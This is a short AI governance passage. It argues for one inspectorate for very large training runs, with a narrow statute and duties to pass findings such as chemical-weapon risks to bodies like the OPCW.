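The argument for a single body is strongest for inspecting very large training runs. Two organisations with separate chip registers could each miss chips the other had counted. They could also give a company contradictory orders, and each additional inspectorate could leak secrets. Human rights, medical uses and technical standards do not raise these problems, so governments can leave them to the bodies that already handle them.

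A statute for the inspectorate should therefore have a narrow purpose clause and a duty to cooperate with other organisations. It should let inspectors accept tests done by qualified national institutes, and require them to warn the right body about dangers outside their own field. For instance, if a test showed that a model could help someone make nerve gas, the inspectorate would pass the finding to the OPCW under agreed rules on secrecy.
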